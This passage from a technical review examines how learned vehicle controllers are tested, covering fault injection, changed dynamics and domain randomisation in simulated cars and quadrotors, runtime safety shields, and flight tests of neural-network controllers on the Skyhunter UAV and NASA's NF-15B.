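Testers can also leave the network unchanged and corrupt the information it receives. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this for simulated cars by introducing faults into obstacle detection, and records how strongly the safety layer reacts. When the layer could use the learned component's lane information, it identified some faulty obstacles as outside the car's lane, and in many cases it released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. A count of interventions would not have distinguished between these two responses.

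The study also shows that the outcome of a demand depends on whether the learned planner adjusts in time. In one driving simulator, every run with an obstacle fault ended early because the planner found a new path too late or not at all. In another, the planner sometimes began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone, and the safety layer gave it verified limits early enough for it to adjust. The car then completed 29 of 39 routes.

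*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses deliberately degraded images to test monitors for a system that lands an aircraft by camera. With all its monitors in use, the system correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, but it also rejected usable images, reducing availability by about 0.3. The test gives a direct estimate of how often the monitors fail when they should act, which clean images could hardly have provided. It does not estimate how often such errors would occur. The paper describes the corruptions as relatively rare in practice, but an engineer would need records from real cameras to estimate how rare.

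### A drone shield with plenty to do

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count of interventions in simulated flight, for a network that flew badly. Lee trained the network to steer a simulated quadrotor between waypoints in a forest, using a forward-facing depth camera. The network first imitated a planner that was given the position of every tree. On recorded flights its commands were typically within 0.02 metres per second of the planner's, but it completed none of its 60 test missions. It had learned to repeat its previous command, which is nearly always right when an expert is flying but useless once the quadrotor drifts off course. After a round of DAgger, it completed 38 of 180 missions and crashed in 130.

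The test forests were new, but the simulated quadrotor was the one the network had trained on. Familiar dynamics did not make the controller stable, because its main difficulty was using the camera to avoid trees.

Lee then added a shield between the network and the autopilot. It stores the positions of obstacles for 15 seconds after the camera detects them, limits how fast the quadrotor can approach them, and allows only slow movement in directions the camera doesn't cover. If the quadrotor gets too close to an obstacle, the shield takes over, backs the quadrotor away along the path already flown and then steers it towards the next waypoint. The shield therefore combines two forms of runtime assurance, because it adjusts commands that break its limits and replaces the network during recovery manoeuvres.

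On the same 180 missions, the success rate rose from 21.1 to 52.2 percent and the crash rate fell from 72.2 to 22.2 percent. The share of missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8 to 23.3 percent. The limits on approaching obstacles changed the network's commands for an average of 12.9 seconds per mission, and the limit on unseen directions changed them for 13.6 seconds. The shield made the aircraft back away an average of 0.87 times per mission. Five other versions of the network improved by about as much.

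Because each mission was flown with and without the shield, the results give a rough estimate of the second factor in the formula. Of the 130 missions that ended in a crash without the shield, 32 also ended in a crash with it. If each of the 130 contained at least one demand, the shield failed to save the quadrotor in about a quarter of them. Another 8 missions ended in a crash only with the shield on. The estimate is rough because the two flights of a mission diverge as soon as the shield changes a command, and the quadrotor may then meet different trees, but it is still far more informative than a simulation in which the shield never has to act.

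The demands also showed that the shield's own manoeuvres were dangerous. In 36 missions with the first version, the quadrotor crashed 11 times, 10 of them while the shield was flying it. Most of the collisions were with trees beside or behind the camera. Lee slowed the shield's retreats and made them obey the limits on approaching obstacles. With the second version, the quadrotor crashed 9 times on the same missions, 7 of them while the shield was flying it, and successes rose from 12 to 20.

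A designer who revises a shield after watching it fail on certain missions may fit it to those missions, much as training fits a controller to its simulator. The later set of 180 missions included the 36 trial missions, so Lee also reported the other 144 separately. The network with the shield completed 52.1 percent of them, almost the same share as in the whole set. That is reassuring, but Lee calls the comparison a partial check because the 144 missions took place in the same 36 forests as the trial missions.

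The shield has no formal guarantee. A short proof shows that the quadrotor would keep its distance from a remembered obstacle if it followed every velocity command exactly, but the simulated quadrotor takes 0.24 seconds to start responding and then lags by about half a second. The shield predicts the position 0.4 seconds ahead, which accounts for the initial delay but not fully for the lag. If the network had been good enough to finish its missions alone, the recovery manoeuvres would seldom have run in simulation, and their faults could have stayed hidden until a real flight.

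## Simulations that change the dynamics after training

A changed-dynamics test keeps the trained controller unchanged but alters the simulated vehicle's physics or moves the controller to a different simulator. It can therefore include model errors that a same-model test leaves out. Simulating a stuck controller or a corrupted camera image gives a safety switch a fault to respond to, but the vehicle still moves as its designers' model predicts. Engineers have run changed-dynamics tests mostly on cars and on quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors. Some controllers failed badly and others lost little performance, and the results depended heavily on what the engineers changed.

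### A car trained for one manoeuvre

A J-turn is a stunt in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards in the direction it was already travelling. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned controller called G-Maneuver that performs the J-turn in five phases: reversing, steering, counter-steering, accelerating and braking. Each phase has one fixed command, and training chooses the commands and when to switch between them. The most important thresholds are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the change of heading at which it starts to counter-steer.

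The training method comes from *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (2025), in which language models revised the phase commands after each simulated trial. The method penalised final heading error, collisions and jerky motion. Every trial was on dry asphalt and began from the same state. Under those conditions, the car ended within 10 degrees of a half-turn in 90.11 percent of trials.

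Chandra Shekar and colleagues then ran the controller once in every combination of these conditions, in the driving simulator CARLA:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather, with its road friction | Clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds |
| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 metres per second |
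| Heading change at which counter-steering starts | 75, 90, 105 degrees |
| Time of day | Day, night |
| Time the run continues afterwards | 0, 5, 10 seconds |

The grid has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials. The last two factors should make no difference and serve as a check on the set-up. They made almost none, so the grid amounts to 192 different conditions with six runs of each.

A trial passed if the car's heading changed by 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was in command, and the car was settled when the controller handed it back. Settled meant that, for the last half second, the car rotated at no more than 20 degrees per second and its direction of travel stayed within 15 degrees of its heading. The training score did not require the car to settle, so a car that was still spinning as it passed 180 degrees could score the same as one that had finished the manoeuvre.

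The car completed the half-turn in 215 trials (18.7 percent) and was also settled in 195 of those (16.9 percent of all trials). It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271.

The simulator's test software had its own, looser score. It measured the heading change over the whole run, including the time after the controller had finished, and counted a run as a success if the change was within 25 degrees of a half-turn and no collision flag was raised. By this score the best setting was a reverse speed of 18 metres per second with counter-steering at 105 degrees, which succeeded in 54.2 percent of trials. But the controller did not complete the turn in any of the 96 trials at that setting. The car typically reached 158 degrees under control and coasted through the rest.

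### How much of the drop came from the dynamics

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute most of the fall from 90 to 17 percent to the test conditions. That is fair, but those conditions included the controller's own thresholds, and changing them alters the controller rather than the car. Six of the twelve threshold combinations had no accepted trial in any weather. At 10 metres per second, by contrast, the published rates work out to 139 accepted trials out of 288, or 48 percent.

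Much of the remaining loss comes from two other conditions. No trial with the half-second wait passed, probably because the simulator had just placed the car in the scene and its suspension was still settling. Only 4.9 percent of the fog trials passed, but the car in the fog trials was already rolling at 0.49 metres per second when the manoeuvre began, so the effect of fog can't be separated from that of a rolling start. If the fog trials and the half-second-wait trials are excluded, the published counts imply that 77 to 86 percent of the trials at 10 metres per second passed. Choosing the best speed after seeing the results makes the controller look better than it is, but this range isn't far below the original 90 percent.

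Rain was the cleanest change to the physics. It cut friction by a third, yet 22.6 percent of trials passed, slightly more than the 20.1 percent in clear weather. The study is therefore weak evidence that different dynamics made the controller fail, but good evidence that the controller depended on its thresholds and starting state. Even the rain result is doubtful, because the simulated car reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 times gravity, which no tyre can produce on asphalt.

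The team found that defect by comparing the simulation with two J-turns in a real Mini Cooper. Both were made at about 6 metres per second, where the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn. The real car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, and its peak slide angle also matched the simulation. But the simulated car had between 3.5 and 11 times the real car's sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of its roll. Both turns were in a region chosen for its safety, so their success can't confirm the failures that the simulation predicted elsewhere.

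G-Maneuver is also only partly comparable to a flight controller, because it holds a fixed command until the next switching point. A network that reads the aircraft's state many times a second can correct some of the effects of a wrong model.

### Quadrotors with added physics

Kunapuli and colleagues isolated the effect of the dynamics better. They trained one quadrotor network on rigid-body physics alone and another on physics that also included motor lag and motor limits. Both networks then followed curved paths in 1,000 trials with the motor effects present. The researchers also tuned the gains of a conventional geometric controller, which computes its commands from formulas, on the same two versions of the physics. The highest possible reward was 15.

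| Controller | Average reward if tuned without motor effects | Average reward if tuned with them |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.94 | 13.05 |
| Geometric controller | 12.71 | 12.60 |

The network trained without motor lag was off its path by 0.86 metres, against 0.16 for the network trained with it. In the simpler physics, which matched its training, a network trained in the same way as the first had scored 14.20, ahead of the geometric controller's 13.45. Once the motors lagged, the network fell far behind the geometric controller, so a test on the training model alone would have ranked the two controllers in the wrong order for the more realistic quadrotor.

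Changing the numbers in the equations reduced the reward much less. When Kunapuli and colleagues drew the mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio from a 20 percent range around their normal values, a network trained on fixed values still scored 13.35. That was a drop of about 6 percent, compared with about 79 percent from adding an effect that the training model lacked.

Bernini and colleagues reported a good result for networks trained on undisturbed dynamics, but their figures are more mixed. When one motor could lose up to a fifth of its maximum power, their best network reached the commanded rotation rate in time in 94 percent of cases, compared with about 97 percent at full power. They describe this drop as very little degradation. But the largest overshoot in each run, averaged over the runs, rose from 6 percent of the commanded change to 81 percent. A success rate can stay high while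 the worst moments of a flight, which a safety switch has to respond to, get much worse.

### A moving gap, a second simulator and ten flights

In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested one network in its training simulator, then in a second simulator, and then on a real quadrotor. The quadrotor, 38 centimetres wide and 10 high, had to fly through a frame 80 centimetres wide and 25 high that swung like a pendulum. An onboard camera located the frame's corners, and the network sent thrust and rotation-rate commands 60 times a second. The training simulator assumed that the quadrotor reached each commanded rotation rate instantly.

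| Setting | Successful runs | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 99.3% | 1,000 |
| Higher-fidelity simulator | 81% | 100 |
| Real quadrotor | 80% | 10 |

The team did not use the second and third settings to train the network or to choose which version to keep, so both were independent tests. They recorded twelve real flights but left out two that lacked external video, although the onboard logs from those two were consistent with success.

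With only ten flights, the 95 percent interval for the real success rate runs from 49 to 94 percent, so the close match between 81 and 80 percent could easily be luck. The flights are still evidence against the training simulator, because if the true success rate were 99.3 percent, two or more failures in ten flights would happen about once in 500 such experiments.

The reason the success rate fell is less clear. Bianco and colleagues blame mismatched dynamics, noise in the camera's detections and differences in how the frame moved, but they do not list the effects that the second simulator added. In both failed flights, the quadrotor crossed too low, by an estimated 4.6 and 9.3 centimetres, and hit the bottom edge of the frame. An error in the vertical dynamics could explain this, but so could the starting position or the camera, because one of the flights began from an unusual height and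 the network always loses sight of the frame shortly before crossing. Running the second simulator again with perfect corner positions would have shown how many of its 19 failures came from the camera.

### Training on randomised dynamics

Domain randomisation is the usual remedy for a network trained on only one dynamics model. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for physical parameters such as mass, motor strength and delay, and keeps them until the episode ends. Training then adjusts the network weights to maximise the average score over the chosen ranges. A control strategy that works for only one set of values lowers that average, so training discourages it.

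The hardware trials by Muratore and colleagues favoured this method, and so do simulation results. *GzDRL* (2026) trained networks to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor, with and without random changes of up to 10 percent in mass, inertia and motor response time. Over 1,000 test episodes with random parameters, the network trained with these changes averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for the other. During training it had scored lower, 398 against 428, because the randomised task was harder. The gain was much smaller in tests by Kunapuli and colleagues, where training on a 20 percent range raised the reward from 13.35 to 13.56.

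*Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) compares two networks under conditions outside their training ranges. Both had trained only on stationary gaps, but the one trained with randomisation was much better at following a moving gap. At 3 metres per second and above, it kept the gap in view while the other quickly lost it. Both had learned from the same expert network, which had itself trained with randomisation, so the comparison shows only the effect of randomisation in the last stage of training.

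Randomisation doesn't always help. Bernini and colleagues also trained networks with partial motor failures and gave them the motor's power loss as an input. The best of these reached the commanded rate in time in 91 percent of the failure tests, slightly worse than the 94 percent for the network trained without failures, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Why the training ranges make a poor test

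*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that domain randomisation depends on the real system's true parameters lying within the randomised ranges. Testing the network on fresh draws from those ranges does not check whether this condition holds. The individual values are new to the network, but they come from the distribution it was trained on, so the test still uses the training dynamics, now a family of models instead of a single one.

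The moving-gap network, for example, was trained with random delays of 30 to 40 milliseconds, random thrust errors of up to 10 percent and random errors in the corner positions. The 99.3 percent came from runs with the same ranges, and none of them simulated the time a quadrotor takes to start rotating. *RoVerFly* (2025) similarly trains a quadrotor to carry loads of up to 0.2 kilograms on cables of up to a metre, then tests it over the same ranges on new flight paths. Testing this way is a sensible check that the network handles everything it was designed for, but it gives little idea of how slower motors would affect it.

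The limit can be calculated exactly for the one-variable system from earlier, x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + 0.5u(k), with the controller u = −gx and gain g. Suppose training draws the control effectiveness at random between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of fixing it at 0.5. A gain of about 2.17 then minimizes the average squared error after one step. Over the whole range, at most 23 percent of an error remains after one step, so the controller easily passes every test on new draws from that range.

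With one step of delay, the same controller is stable only if the effectiveness is below 0.46, so the error would grow without limit for about 70 percent of the values on which the controller had just passed. Randomisation protects only against the errors it includes, and training did not randomise the delay. If it had, the gain would have had to be below 1.67, which keeps the controller stable across the range with or without the delay.

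### What a second simulator can miss

Engineers can also run the controller in a simulator that someone else wrote. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this step into a system for developing quadrotor networks. The networks train in VisFly, a simulator designed for speed, and can then run unmodified in AirSim, which has separate physics and more realistic sensors. This step is meant to check that the network's logic still works, test how it performs under different dynamics and find behavior that suits only one simulator, before a crash can damage real equipment.

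The plan is sound, but Sun and colleagues report no AirSim scores, so readers can't tell how much performance the networks lost when moved to that simulator. Such gaps are common. According to *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), a review of 38 studies of small-scale vehicles found that few examined the differences between simulation and hardware in depth.

Sun and colleagues rely more on measurement than on randomisation. They measured the motors on a test stand, computed the moments of inertia from a detailed digital model of the aircraft, and sent the same step commands to the real and simulated quadrotors, adjusting the simulated delay until the responses matched. During training, they kept the physical parameters fixed and randomised mainly starting positions, speeds and obstacles. The networks flew on the real quadrotor without further tuning. However, if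 engineers use the same measured values in the training and test simulators, any measurement error will be in both.

In their hardware-in-the-loop test, unlike the one in Kansas, a real quadrotor flies in an empty room. Cameras track its position, and the simulator generates the images it would see among virtual obstacles. Because the dynamics are real, the test can reveal an error in the dynamic model without the quadrotor hitting a physical obstacle.

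Two independent simulators can also agree because both leave out the same physics. *FALCON-S* (2026), a simulator for fixed-wing aircraft flying close to the ground, models ground effect, the change in lift and drag near a surface. Its designers compared it with JSBSim, an established flight simulator, from starting heights of 1, 10 and 100 metres. With ground effect absent from both simulators, altitude and pitch rate had correlations of at least 0.999, even from one metre, where ground effect would strongly affect a real aircraft.

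The simulated aircraft in the comparison also flew with no control inputs, so the agreement doesn't show how strongly the elevator or ailerons act, which decides stability in the one-variable example. Correlation also doesn't detect differences of scale. If one simulated aircraft always pitched twice as fast as the other, their pitch rates would still correlate perfectly. The designers also had a controller tuned in FALCON-S fly an aircraft in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. They treat its stable flight there only as qualitative evidence of robustness.

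The choice of second simulator should depend on the type of fault being tested for. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran driving tests in pairs of simulators. A pair with different vehicle physics (one modelled the car as rigid, the other as flexible) was better at exposing control faults, while a pair with different graphics was better at exposing perception faults. The study recommends repeating each failure in a second simulator to check whether the first simulator caused it. For a flight controller, a failure in only one simulator still matters because it may mean that the controller's stability margin is smaller than the difference between the two models.

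### Choosing what to hold out

Held-out parameters are those that a tester changes but training kept fixed. Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose theirs with a form of hazard analysis that works backwards from physical limits. For each limit, they asked how the car could exceed it, which measurement would reveal this, which command would cause it and which condition would make that command more likely. That condition became a test parameter. For a small aircraft, the failure might be a stall, the measurement the angle of attack, the command too much elevator, and the condition an elevator that is stronger than modelled or a command that arrives late.

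The quadrotor results suggest that testers should prioritize adding effects missing from the training model over widening the ranges of those already in it. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), which describes a drone simulator, states that motor lag and delayed commands are usually the largest unmodelled effects on small quadrotors and recommends including them in training. Testers who follow that advice have to hold out other effects for the test, such as the shape of the thrust curve or a bent propeller.

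How far to change each parameter depends on how accurately it is known, and some are known much better than others. Sun and colleagues estimated their moments of inertia to within 10 percent, but their communication delay was below 30 milliseconds with the computer on board and about 90 milliseconds with it on the ground. Shukla's drastic retuning of the Skyhunter in flight suggests that fixed-wing aircraft can differ from their models by more than the 10 or 20 percent common in these studies.

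Testers should also change parameters together. In the J-turn trials, later counter-steering helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second but prevented the turn at 6, and a test that varied one threshold at a time would have missed this. The number of trials in a full grid grows quickly, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues tried a search that starts with the extreme values and then tests points between neighbours with different outcomes. It ran 55 percent of the grid's trials and found 181 of the 195 that passed, but missed two small regions where the controller occasionally worked.

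The combinations of changed properties must also be physically possible. *RAPTOR* (2025), which trains one network to fly many quadrotor designs, samples related properties such as size, mass and inertia jointly, because sampling them independently would produce aircraft that nobody could build. A controller's failure on such an aircraft would be weak evidence that it would fail on a real one.

Once somebody uses the results from held-out parameters to improve the controller, those parameters are part of the training process, and the next test needs new ones. A test of a safety switch must change the simulated vehicle but keep the switch's old model. Updating both would restore the match that made the switch's predictions look reliable.

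### Counting interventions when the model is wrong

No one appears to have published a count of how often a safety switch acts when a network flies a fixed-wing aircraft with changed dynamics, so the question left open by the Kansas experiment is still unanswered. A few studies have counted this for other systems.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) trained networks that also decide how long to wait before the next measurement, with a runtime assurance layer that checks the predicted next state. The tests changed the system's mass but not the layer's model. When an inverted pendulum had 70 percent of its normal mass, it swung faster than the layer predicted, and the layer acted on an average of 30 percent of steps. Runs that began near upright were safe, but those that began at larger angles triggered the layer persistently. At 130 percent of the normal mass, the layer acted on 5 percent of steps.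 For a quadrotor with the same changes of mass, it acted on at most 0.2 percent. The paper attributes the difference to the safety margin, which was 9.0 degrees for the quadrotor and 1.9 for the pendulum. Changed dynamics can therefore trigger the layer often or almost never, and a tester may have to try several changes to trigger it often enough for a useful test.

In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a safety filter monitors an automatic assistant that helps a human pilot. The filter was active 67 to 100 percent of the time in four simulated fault scenarios. One fault was a 35-fold increase in the assistant's own gain, so part of this activity came from a bad controller rather than changed dynamics.

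The most informative experiment varied the true and the assumed dynamics separately. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a filter meant to keep a simulated car inside a corridor using an assumed value for tyre grip. It ran 30 trials for each of 81 combinations of true and assumed grip. When the two values matched, the car completed every trial, and errors of up to about 0.10 did no harm. With a true grip of 0.92, an error of 0.20 in either direction made the car leave the corridor in 40 to 43 percent of trials. At an error of 0.30, it left in about 90 percent.

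A filter that assumed too little grip intervened too much, and its cautious commands could carry the car out of the corridor. Assuming too much grip made the filter overestimate the car's safety margin. The filter intervened less as the assumed grip rose, from 92 percent of the time at the lowest value to 60 percent at the highest. An over-optimistic model therefore reduces interventions while making the car less safe, so testers need to record how often the car leaves its safe zone as well as how often the filter intervenes.

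## Flight tests of neural network controllers and their safety limits

A flight test includes every physical effect that the simulator's designers left out or got wrong. Few learned controllers have flown on fixed-wing aircraft, but one performed better than control theory's examples of fragile controllers would suggest.

### Three Kansas controllers that passed in simulation

Shukla took three kinds of controller from simulation to the real Skyhunter. The linear quadratic regulator oscillated until he retuned it. He then tested two networks trained to imitate the regulator, one for lateral and one for longitudinal motion. In simulation, the lateral network had stayed within limits in 9,997 of 10,000 flights, and the longitudinal network in 9,988. On the aircraft, the lateral network kept the Skyhunter stable but couldn't follow the course, and the pilot took over after 18.5 seconds. The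 team engaged the longitudinal network twice. Each time the aircraft lost about 32 feet in 3.5 seconds, and on the second attempt the controls moved so fast that the team switched the network off.

The third controller was a network trained by reinforcement learning, and it flew well. It took the errors in airspeed and pitch angle as input and set the throttle and elevator. Training took 152,404 episodes and about 50 hours, all on the linear model of level flight at 50.63 feet per second. Between November 2019 and March 2020, the network flew 21 scenarios in 15 flight tests, for a total of 69 minutes and about 40 miles. Shukla never retrained or retuned it between flights. Airspeeds ranged from 41 to 78 feet per second, and the wind reached 13.9 miles per hour with gusts to 17.4. When the operator raised the commanded airspeed from 63 to 68 feet per second, the aircraft reached it in about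 three seconds and held its altitude to within 15 feet.

These flights are good evidence that a controller trained on a crude model can be stable on a real aircraft, even at speeds more than 50 percent above the one the model describes. But the network handled only longitudinal control. The retuned regulator controlled the ailerons and rudder, and conventional guidance software turned altitude errors into a desired pitch angle. Shukla also trained a lateral network but tested it only in simulation. The longitudinal network didn't have to find the settings for steady flight, because its commands were offsets from a trim value. The elevator trim ranged from −1.3 to −10.4 degrees across scenarios.

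It's unclear why the reinforcement-learning network succeeded where the other controllers failed. Its lack of a pitch-rate input probably isn't enough to explain the difference. Shukla did have to cut the regulator's gain from pitch rate to elevator by 78 percent, but the longitudinal imitation network also had no pitch-rate input and flew badly. The reinforcement-learning network may have responded more gently because its training score penalised large control movements, whereas the imitation network copied a regulator whose gains were too strong for the real aircraft. Shukla credits reinforcement learning with producing a more general controller. He flew only one network trained this way, so we can't tell from the flights whether a second training run would have produced an equally robust one.

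### How the network compared with the regulator

In two of the scenarios, the retuned regulator and the network flew the same mission a few minutes apart in the same flight. In one, the commanded airspeed changed at each corner of a racetrack course, and in the other, the aircraft descended 50 feet and climbed back. Shukla measured the average errors after giving the aircraft time to settle.

| Mission | Error | Regulator | Network |
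|---|---|---|---|
| Changing airspeed | Airspeed | 1.49 ft/s | 1.39 ft/s |
| Changing airspeed | Altitude | 11.87 ft | 13.09 ft |
| Changing altitude | Airspeed | 0.76 ft/s | 2.73 ft/s |
| Changing altitude | Altitude | 11.34 ft | 9.83 ft |

Each controller did better on two of the four measures. Most of the differences are small enough that a change in the wind could explain them, since each controller flew each mission only once. The exception is airspeed during the altitude changes, where the network's error was more than three times the regulator's. The network also varied the throttle more than the regulator did, and the elevator less.

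Tracking errors don't measure how close a controller is to instability. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, argue that to work in practice, a controller needs accurate tracking, control signals that the hardware can follow, and robustness, which they measure by gain margin and delay margin. They point out that many comparisons of learned controllers cover only tracking. The Kansas comparison covers tracking and control use but does not report stability margins, so it is unclear whether the network had ample margin or whether a slower servo would have caused the oscillations seen with the regulator.

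### Safeguards on the Skyhunter

A pilot took off by remote control and engaged the regulator once the aircraft was flying level. After a few laps, the ground operator gave the network control of the throttle and elevator. The pilot could take over at any time. An onboard safety switch monitored the network's commands and returned control to the regulator if it flagged them as unstable. This switch flew before Lal and colleagues published their recoverable zone, so its flights aren't evidence about that zone.

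Shukla describes one occasion when the switch handed control from the network to the regulator. This happened in the windiest scenario, with steady wind at about two fifths of the aircraft's trim speed, after the network had flown for around 60 seconds. The recorded flight shows no sign of trouble. On the straight legs, the network had held altitude within 5 feet and airspeed within 2.8 feet per second, while the regulator's airspeed varied by 5 feet per second.

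The handover shows that the switch could act on the real aircraft and that the regulator could take over safely in a strong wind. The switch's intervention looks like a false alarm, though nobody can rule out that the network was about to fail. Either way, a single intervention during stable flight gives almost no information about whether the switch would catch a dangerous command.

Shukla then retrained the network on 67,393 recorded moments of flight. None of them included a failure, because the aircraft had been stable throughout. The network could therefore learn how the real Skyhunter responds in ordinary flight, but not what happens when control is lost. The retrained network scored higher than the original in 70 percent of 10,000 simulated flights, with an average gain of less than a tenth of a percent. Those simulations used the old dynamic model, so they couldn't show whether the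 retrained network would fly the real aircraft better. Shukla, Benyamen and colleagues (2025) later presented the evolving controller in a control engineering journal paper, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Uncrewed Aircraft*.

### A fighter whose network learned in flight

NASA had flown a different kind of neural network controller years earlier, on a much larger aircraft with pilots on board. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes flights in 2006 of the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The project aimed to build a control system that could adjust to damage without identifying what had broken.

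The NF-15B network's weights changed during flight, unlike those of the Kansas network. A conventional controller used a simplified aerodynamic model to calculate the control movements needed for the response the pilot asked for, and ordinary feedback corrected the remaining errors. The network added a further correction in pitch, roll and yaw. Each correction was a weighted sum of inputs such as the pitch-rate error. The learning rule changed each weight 80 times a second, in proportion to the product of the current error and that weight's input. A damping term helped keep the weights from growing too large.

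A network that learns in flight can't become over-adapted to a simulator as a pre-trained one can, but engineers still used a simulator to choose the settings that governed its learning. One setting was the dead zone, a range of small errors that didn't trigger learning, which kept the network from constantly adjusting to trivial disturbances. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the team flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator and set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they saw. A mistaken assumption in the simulation could therefore still affect the network through these settings.

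### The floating limiter

The network ran on a single computer with no duplicate. The engineers mainly feared a hardover, a fault that drives a command rapidly to its extreme and holds it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the first safeguard in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. It disconnected the network when a measurement such as acceleration or bank angle crossed a fixed limit. They tested it in simulation by injecting a hardover that pitched the nose up. The safeguard acted at 6 g, or six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft was already rotating so fast that the load peaked at about 10.5 g. When they injected a roll hardover, the safeguard never acted, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

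The engineers added a floating limiter, which monitors the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It places a window around the command and works as follows:

- Inside the window, the command can change at any speed.
- The window slowly moves to centre itself on the command.
- If the command reaches the edge, the limiter slows it to the speed of the window, signals the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
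- If the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, the limiter disconnects the network and the aircraft returns to its conventional control system.
- A command that crosses a fixed outer boundary causes immediate disconnection.

This design uses the speed of a command to distinguish a fault from a large correction that the aircraft needs. The correction for a jammed tail surface is large and steady but can build up slowly enough for the window to follow, while a hardover is too fast. In the version that Larson and colleagues tested, the pitch window moved by at most 90 degrees per second squared each second, and its timer lasted a tenth of a second. A runaway pitch command could therefore gain only about 9 degrees per second squared after reaching the edge, compared with an outer boundary of 300. With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

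The team repeated these injected faults every half second throughout simulated turns and rolls, so a 20-second manoeuvre tested the limiter 40 times. In level flight with a jammed tail surface, the limiter reduced the peak load from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g. The team didn't fly conditions in which a hardover produced more than 80 percent of the aircraft's design load, unless further simulations with recorded pilot inputs cleared them.

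Those load predictions came from another model, which had its own errors. Bomben and colleagues had first tried to run the loads model on board as a safety monitor, but it needed too much memory. They later concluded that it wouldn't have been accurate enough either, because engineers had to adjust its limits after comparing them with loads measured in flight. The floating limiter doesn't predict the aircraft's motion while it operates, so an error in the aerodynamic model can't affect it directly, but engineers chose its window and timer settings in simulation.

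The limiter can also let through commands that keep the aircraft oscillating. It permits fast movement within the window on the assumption that no command will continue in one direction long enough to do harm, so a command that swings back and forth inside the window will pass.

### Deliberate failures and disengagements

The flight team degraded the NF-15B in two ways. The first changed how the canards moved. These are small wings ahead of the main wing that normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. Software multiplied this movement by a factor, where 1 was normal and lower values made the aircraft less stable. The second froze the left stabilator, one of two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then had half its usual effect and also rolled the aircraft.

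The team started with the mildest failures and checked each one before asking pilots to evaluate it. In these checks, the pilots deliberately disengaged the experimental system during 3 g turns, rolls at half of full stick movement, and rolling reversals at 3 g. Bomben and colleagues report that all the resulting disturbances were benign. Loads mostly stayed below 70 percent of the design limit, with a few peaks of up to 84 percent on the ailerons.

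These tests are stronger evidence about the handover than the single switch action on the Skyhunter, because they covered several demanding manoeuvres and included aircraft with injected failures. They don't test detection, since the pilots chose when to disengage. The floating limiter automatically disconnected the system a few times during aggressive flying, but not during normal flying. Bomben and colleagues don't describe injecting a hardover in flight, so the evidence that the limiter would catch one in time comes from simulation.

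### Mixed ratings from two pilots

Two test pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 count as satisfactory. With the canard factor at −0.5, the network generally helped with pitch control. In formation flight, the first pilot's rating for precise tracking improved from 3 to 2 and the second pilot's from 4 to 2. While tracking another aircraft in a 3 g turn, however, the second pilot found that the network made sideways control worse.

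The results were less favourable with the frozen stabilator. The table gives the ratings for precise tracking in formation flight. With the network on, the second pilot rated pitch and roll separately.

| Position of the frozen stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
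| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 |

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it oscillating. Pilot A did not have this problem in roll. His first two ratings, both for the same failure without the network, improved from 5 to 3 between flights because he had learned to fly with the failure. Such learning makes it hard to isolate the network's effect.

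Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation to individual weights. One weight had grown to reduce the unwanted pitching that came with roll commands, but it also distorted the roll response. In a linear model of the aircraft, they restored the normal roll response by increasing the size of another weight, in the roll part of the network, from 0.15 to 0.5. The network hadn't made this change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

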